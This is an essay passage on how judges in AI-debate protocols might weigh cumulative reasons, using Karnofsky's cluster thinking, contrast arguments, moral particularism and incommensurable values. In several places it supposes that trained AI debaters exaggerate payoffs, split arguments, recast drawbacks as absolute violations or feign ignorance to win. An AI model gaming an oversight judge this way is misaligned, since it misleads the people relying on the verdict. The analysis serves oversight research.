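British parliamentary debating, the format of the world university championships, comes closer to weighing a whole case. Its judges ask which team would have persuaded an intelligent, well-informed listener. An unanswered argument keeps only the force it already had, and a team can lose one point without losing the others. But two judges may disagree about how strong an unanswered argument is, which the policy debaters' convention is meant to prevent.

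## Debating what to do: cluster thinking and holistic judgement

Courts mostly ask what happened, but Irving and colleagues also meant debate to help people decide what to do. In one of their examples, two agents use Eve's résumé to debate the question "Should we interview Eve?" They also suggest that a system operating a robot could hold one debate for each action.

Practical decisions often rest on many modest considerations. One reader of Sinick's post on weak arguments had dismissed smartphones for years because no single app made them worth having, but later realized that many slightly useful apps added up to a substantial benefit. If refuting one point could decide a debate, an opponent of smartphones could have won by showing that the compass app was useless.

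### One model or several perspectives

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, described two ways of deciding what to do. In *sequence thinking*, a person builds one explicit model, makes a best guess about each part of it, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In *cluster thinking*, a person considers the decision from several perspectives, notes which option looks best from each, and weighs the results, limiting how much the uncertain perspectives count. A perspective can be a detailed calculation or a rough observation, such as that similar plans have usually gone badly.

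Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonization more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar for each and then applies discounts. In his example, the estimate for the research is cut by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organization, 80% because experts prefer the other charity, and 95% because similar charities have a worse record. That leaves 1/8,000 of the original figure. The estimate for vaccination is halved twice, which leaves a quarter. The research still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, and it easily can be if the sequence thinker assumes enough people will live on other planets.

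A cluster thinker considers the same facts but treats the calculation about space as one uncertain perspective among several. Karnofsky would give a shaky argument no more weight if it implied that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another than if it implied 10 times. The cluster thinker chooses vaccination because the more reliable perspectives favor it.

He uses "uncertainty" to mean the chance that a conclusion would change if people had more information or a better model. A 50% chance that a charity fails for some unforeseen reason is uncertain in this sense, unlike a 50% chance that a coin lands heads. He also asks for more reliable support when a conclusion is strange.

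Karnofsky's first argument for cluster thinking is that one bad estimate can ruin a single model. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for signing up for cryonics, which means freezing bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson's case depends on ten propositions, each of which he thought 50% to 80% likely, so the chance that all ten hold is between about 0.1% and 11%. If he should have given just one of them a probability of 1 in 100,000, the combined estimate would be at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasters usually combine several models and distrust any model that disagrees wildly with the rest.

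### A discussion that ends in a decision

Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking only for the final choice. He thinks sequence thinking is better for discussion and for generating new ideas, because other people can examine its steps. He also believes the world needs more of it. A cluster thinker often can't list the perspectives behind a judgment or explain their weights, and may offer one unconvincing reason when asked. GiveWell therefore worked out a charity's effects step by step and then gave the result limited weight in its recommendations.

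Debate between AI systems combines discussion with decision-making, because the verdict determines which answers the agents learn to give. Karnofsky distinguished between the two when writing about charities, so applying his distinction to debate is an inference. It suggests that a judge might mistake an explicit model for a good reason to act because the model gives debaters something to argue about.

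Another reader of Sinick's post thought that relying on one strong argument might be reasonable for someone who knows only what the debaters say. Strong arguments are rare, so a debater who has one will probably use it. This is a fair defense of a judge who can't investigate the question independently, but it works less well when the argument seems strong only because it contains a very large number.

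Karnofsky gives the example of a drunk person who has thought of an argument for jumping from a height. Rechecking the argument won't help much, because the person's judgment is still impaired. It is safer to refuse to do anything so unusual. Similar caution makes sense for a debate judge, who knows far less than the debaters. The judge could decline to act on an argument even after finding no flaw in it.

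A judge who always did this would never learn anything surprising from a debate. Karnofsky advises someone in the debater's position to make the argument more reliable, for example by improving an estimate that both sides already accept or by finding unrelated arguments for the same conclusion. He admits that he initially resisted several ideas, such as the benefits of letting more people move between countries for work, because he underestimated how thoroughly others had investigated them.

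### One large number against four modest reasons

Suppose a foundation can fund crop research or a group of clinics. Alice argues for the research because, in her model, it has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 times as much good as the clinics and a 99% chance of doing nothing. Bob argues for the clinics for four modest reasons: they are better run, most experts prefer them, similar programs have a good record, and the foundation would soon see whether they were working.

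If the clinics are worth 1, the research has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so Alice's model favors it by a factor of ten. A sequence thinker might take account of Bob's reasons by halving that figure for each one. A cluster thinker might give each of Bob's reasons 1 point and Alice's model at most 2, whatever numbers it contains:

| Situation | Expected value of the research (clinics = 1) | Points for research and clinics, with the limit |
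|---|---|---|
| Alice's model alone | 10 | 2 to 0 |
| All four of Bob's reasons count | 0.6 | 2 to 4 |
| Alice refutes one of them | 1.25 | 2 to 3 |
| All four count, but Alice claims a payoff of 10,000 | 6.3 | 2 to 4 |

In the expected-value calculation, Bob needs all four reasons, and Alice can overcome them by adding a zero to her payoff. With the limit, Bob can lose one reason and still win, and the extra zero makes no difference. But the result depends on where the judge sets the limit, and Alice would win if her model were allowed 5 points instead of 2. The debaters would therefore have to argue about how reliable her model is, which is probably the most useful topic for them.

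Karnofsky also published a formal version of his view. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, applied it in a comment on the GiveWell post. He averaged the models' estimates, weighting each by 1/u², where u is the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose Alice's model gives an estimate of 10 for the value of the research, with an uncertainty of 20, and Bob's perspectives together give an estimate of 0.5, with an uncertainty of 1. The weighted average is about 0.52. If Alice multiplies her estimate by ten and the judge also multiplies its uncertainty by ten, the average falls to 0.50. Exaggerating would then gain her nothing, which matters when training rewards debaters for winning.

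Beckstead thought the formula could also go wrong. If one model gives 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10 and another gives 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100, the average is about 1,089, although under the second model the answer is almost certainly much higher. Karnofsky defended this result. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, argued that when two models with such small uncertainties differ so much, one of them is probably badly wrong, and the truth is unlikely to lie in between. Debaters could help by looking for the source of the disagreement instead of averaging.

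### How Alice and Bob would play

The one-flaw rule treats both debaters badly. Bob could win by showing that Alice overstated the research's chance of success, which is only 0.5%. But the research's expected value would still be 5, and her model would still support her conclusion. To reverse that conclusion, he would have to show that the chance is below 0.1%. Records of 300 similar projects with no successes would favor 0.1% over 1% by about 15 to 1, but few judges will have such records.

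Alice's model, like the railway argument, is easy to present but worthless if Bob shows that the research can't work. Bob has to explain four reasons, and Alice can attack whichever is easiest. If each reason has an independent 20% chance of containing an error she can expose, she has a 59% chance of finding at least one. A judge following the one-flaw rule would then side with her. If the judge instead applied the limit and weighed the remaining reasons, he would still prefer the clinics about 82% of the time, even if Alice attacked all four reasons and her own model survived.

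Bob needs three reasons to outweigh Alice's model, and presenting three carries a 49% risk of exposure. Presenting only one would lower the risk to 20%, but one reason would not outweigh the model. If the judge had a scale for adding expert opinion and good management together, Bob could state a total and let Alice challenge part of it, as in the debates about the letter.

### What the limit costs

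The limit could also lead the foundation to do much less good. If Alice's 1% is correct, the clinics turn out to be the better choice 99 times out of 100. But over 1,000 independent choices like this one, funding the research every time would produce about 10 successes, worth 10,000 in total. Following Bob and funding the clinics every time would produce 1,000, a tenth as much.

Robert Wiblin made a similar objection in the comments on the GiveWell post. He suspected that cluster thinking improves the typical result but lowers the average, because it fails when the most is at stake. He imagined someone who believes that nothing exists beyond the solar system and is choosing between a charity for space colonization and one that helps people now. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10^22 times larger than this person thought. If the size of space already had the most weight that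 cluster thinking allows a single consideration, the discovery would not affect the choice.

Wiblin acknowledged that sequence thinking has the opposite problem. A stranger could promise an enormous benefit in exchange for someone's wallet, and even a minute chance that the promise was true would seem to justify handing it over. Karnofsky denied that cluster thinking worsens the average outcome. He used his example of the drunk person to argue that it prevents disastrous mistakes as well as common ones.

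This disagreement affects how to train a judge. If the trainers reward a judge for choosing the option that later turns out better, the judge will learn to prefer the clinics even when Alice's model is correct. If they reward the judge according to how much good the chosen option does, it should learn to prefer the research, but the first success might come only after hundreds of examples.

Beckstead worried about grave risks as well as large benefits. In his example, refusing to do something would be rude, odd and against company policy, but doing it might conceivably cause a nuclear meltdown. He thought the one uncertain reason should be able to outweigh the three certain ones. Karnofsky replied that his limit on a reason's weight depends on how uncertain the reason is. A moderately certain reason can carry a lot of weight if the stakes are high, and only an extremely uncertain one must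 carry little. This answers Beckstead's example if the danger is reasonably well understood, but a judge who first hears of the danger in a debate may not know whether it is.

Debaters could also exploit the limit by splitting arguments. Alice might present three slightly different versions of her model and claim 2 points for each, beating Bob's 4. Cotton-Barratt noticed this kind of problem in Karnofsky's formal version, where adding a small variation of an existing model can change the answer although it provides almost no new information. Karnofsky agreed that the best solution was to track which models are independent. A judge could therefore apply one limit to each group of related arguments, and Alice and Bob could debate which arguments belong together.

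### When one reason fails and nine remain

Helen Toner, another commenter on the GiveWell post, pointed out that cluster thinking looks a lot like rationalization. When somebody refutes one argument, the rationalizer produces another. Beckstead similarly worried that if he had ten arguments for a view and lost one, he could comfort himself with the other nine. He thought a good cluster thinker should reexamine the remaining arguments whenever one fails.

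A calculation supports him. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that Bob is rationalizing. If he is, 60% of his arguments are bad, and if he isn't, 10% are. The judge picks one argument at random and finds it is bad. The chance that Bob is rationalizing rises to 60%, and the expected share of bad arguments among the others doubles from 20% to 40%. So the judge can reasonably discount Bob's case by more than the one refuted argument, though by much less than the whole case.

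If Alice examines all ten arguments and reports a bad one, the judge's suspicion rises only from 20% to about 28%, because an honest list of ten would contain at least one bad argument 65% of the time. This is another reason for the judge to draw the argument at random instead of letting the opponent choose it.

### Do reasons have fixed values?

So far we have assumed that each of Bob's reasons keeps the same weight from one decision to the next. Philosophers have questioned this assumption because many moral arguments depend on it.

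In 1975, the philosopher James Rachels used such an argument about euthanasia. Some people think that killing a patient is worse than letting the patient die. Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and does nothing. Rachels thought the second man had behaved as badly as the first. He concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally in euthanasia either.

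Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, called this a contrast argument. He objected, as Brown (2020) explains in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, that such arguments rely on the unstated assumption that value is additive. If killing always makes an act worse by a fixed amount, it must do so in the drowning cases too. But if the amount depends on the other circumstances, it could be zero there and large in a hospital.

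Debaters would be tempted to use a contrast argument because it looks like single-point refutation. Suppose Bob says that Eve's Portuguese is a reason to interview her. Alice describes two accountants, one of whom knows Portuguese, who both have only English-speaking clients, and the judge agrees that neither is better. That doesn't refute Bob if Eve's clients would be Brazilian.

Brown agrees that simple addition fails but thinks a more careful version works. One of his examples is a view he traces to Kant, that happiness makes things better when a virtuous person has it and worse when a vicious person does. No fixed value for happiness can fit that view. But Brown says simple addition counts some things twice. The statements "she is virtuous" and "she is happy" overlap, since both imply that she is virtuous or happy. Simple addition even implies that every statement has a value of zero,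 because adding a statement to itself would double its value without changing its meaning.

Brown's corrected rule is v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not X, or Y). The last term covers only what Y adds to X. Suppose the four possible combinations have these values:

| Outcome | Value of the outcome | Value of the statement that it is not the case |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 4 | −3 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 1 | 0 |
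| Vicious and happy | −2 | 3 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 0 | 1 |

To say that somebody is virtuous and happy is to deny the other three outcomes, and the values of those denials add up to 0 + 3 + 1 = 4. The other rows work the same way. Brown concludes that this kind of additivity hardly restricts which moral views people can hold.

However, the correction doesn't help much in a debate. Alice and Bob could again state a total and search for an error in its parts, but the judge would have to value statements such as "she is not both vicious and happy". The only obvious way to do that is to judge the four complete outcomes first. Ten yes-or-no features would give 1,024 outcomes, and a judge who could already value them all wouldn't need the debate.

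Defenders of ordinary weighing can reply that fixed values are simple, are often accurate enough, and explain why considerations seem to pull in opposite directions during a hard choice. A debate can probably handle a few interactions between reasons as separate items, as with the details about the letter, but not a case in which every reason depends on all the others.

### Reasons that change sides

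Dancy (2001) defends a more radical view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. According to his holism about reasons, a reason for something in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even a reason against it. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. For somebody who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Likewise, an act being illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but may be a reason to do it when the point is to protest against the law.

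Dancy distinguishes two kinds of moral principle. An absolute principle holds that every act of some type, such as breaking a promise, is wrong. A contributory principle holds only that breaking a promise always counts against an act, whatever else counts for it. Contributory principles fit a cumulative case better, but Dancy rejects the need for them too. He thinks moral thought can work without reasons that always count the same way.

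He thinks two people who disagree can still argue by discussing a simpler case that resembles theirs. The comparison shows how a feature might matter in their case, but not how it must matter. A debate judge could learn from such comparisons, but neither side could use one to refute the other conclusively. In the résumé debate, an example of a successful employee who had changed jobs often would show that frequent changes needn't be a bad sign, but not that they aren't one in Eve's case.

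Critics object that the reasons in Dancy's examples depend on deeper ones. Illegality might matter because breaking a fair law is unfair to others, and that deeper reason could stay the same while the importance of legality varied. Some reasons also seem to count the same way in every case. For example, it is hard to think of a case where an animal's suffering is no objection to the act that causes it.

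Berker (2007) raises a more basic problem for particularists like Dancy, who deny that any finite set of rules determines either when a feature is a reason or how the reasons in a case combine. Berker argues that anyone who accepts both denials has no coherent idea of what a reason for action is. If nothing general connects a consideration to any verdict, it is unclear what a debater means by calling it a reason.

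Debate may not need to settle this dispute, because the judge only has to decide what a reason contributes in the present case, and Dancy allows that people can do that. But his view counts against giving a reason the same weight in every debate. It also makes it harder to agree on an aggregator, and the protocols that reward robust cumulative cases need an agreed one.

### Options that nobody can rank

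A choice may have no best option even when the judge understands every reason. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2025) call two options *incommensurable* if neither is better and they are not equally good. Their example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but many people think it wouldn't be.

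Philosophers disagree about what this shows. One career may really be better, even though nobody can tell which. Or "better" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that there is no definite answer. Derek Parfit thought such options could be roughly equal. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues for a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. Careers in accounting and skydiving might be on a par.

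If the judge has to pick a winner between such options, the verdict will depend on which debater argues better, and the user may take the verdict as evidence that one career is better. Alice could instead argue for ignorance, as in the holiday debate, but Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward this only if she defends it successfully. In a game, she might say that the outcome is too distant to settle in a debate of 100 moves. Bob then tries to win within 100 moves while she tries to delay him, and if he succeeds, he has shown that she was wrong.

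For values, the test could be a small improvement. Alice could ask whether $1,000 more a year would make the legal career better than the musical one. If the judge says no, the two were probably not exactly equal. Bob could reply with a larger sum that would settle the matter, such as $50,000. The user would then learn roughly how much more the legal career would have to pay, which is more useful than a verdict for either side.

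However, this test can't distinguish incommensurable options from options that the judge finds hard to compare. Someone who only roughly knew each career's value would also be unmoved by an extra $1,000. Alice might therefore win by claiming that there is no fact about which career is better, when more information would have shown which one is.

Alice could also use the argument to avoid losing with a bad option, since almost any two things differ in kind. Andersson and Hsieh summarize Chang's reply. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, even if he and Michelangelo seem too different to compare. Between the bad sculptor and Michelangelo, we can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last. Chang finds it implausible that one small improvement could make comparison impossible, and concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Other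 philosophers reject this reasoning, but Alice would at least have to explain where in the series comparison becomes impossible.

Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to claim that nobody can know. Trainers could notice if agents did this constantly. They might not notice when an agent should have admitted ignorance but its opponent couldn't prove that it should have. Admitting ignorance also doesn't settle what to do. If Alice and Bob agree that nobody knows the chance that the crop research will succeed, the foundation still has to choose between spending its money and keeping it.

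### When one point should decide

Some practical questions do depend on a single point. If the job requires a medical license and Eve doesn't have one, her languages, her references and any other merits Bob adds don't matter. The one-flaw rule gives the right result in this case. A judge who deducted only a limited number of points for the missing license would interview somebody the hospital couldn't hire.

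A moral objection might also be decisive. Andersson and Hsieh describe James Griffin's view that one value *trumps* another if any amount of the first, however small, is worth more than any amount of the second. If a patient's right to refuse surgery trumps convenience, twenty convenient features can't justify a plan that violates it. Someone who accepts an absolute principle against operating on patients who refuse can reject the plan just by showing that it breaks the principle. Dancy notes that absolute principles can't conflict. If one forbids an act that another requires, at least one is false. A debater can therefore defeat an absolute principle with a single counterexample, and it makes sense to end the debate there.

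Agents trained under the one-flaw rule would have reason to present every drawback as a violated right or an impossibility. Bob could test such a claim by describing a case in which the judge would accept a small violation for a large benefit. If the judge would let a hospital break a promise of confidentiality to stop an epidemic, then confidentiality doesn't outweigh every benefit. It might still matter a great deal, but the judge would have to weigh it against the benefits.

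Weighing is also risky because its result is hard to check. A manager who says that Eve "isn't right overall" may have combined twenty observations well or may dislike people from her town. Karnofsky admits that he often mistakes rationalizations for sound judgments of this kind, and vice versa. He thinks the transparency of sequence thinking offers partial protection if people seek out criticism, but he warns against confusing transparent reasoning with good reasoning.

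Testers can look for bias without making the judge explain each weight by submitting the same résumé under two names and checking whether the verdict changes. This resembles a contrast argument but avoids the mistake Kagan identified, because the testers don't assume that the name would have the same effect in every other case. They can repeat the comparison with many résumés. If a judge invited 30% of candidates with one name and 25% with the other, about 1,250 résumés under each name would usually be enough to detect the difference. That is impractical with a human manager but easy with a language model. The test finds only biases that somebody has thought to look for, so a prejudice against an unusual combination of traits could easily go undetected.
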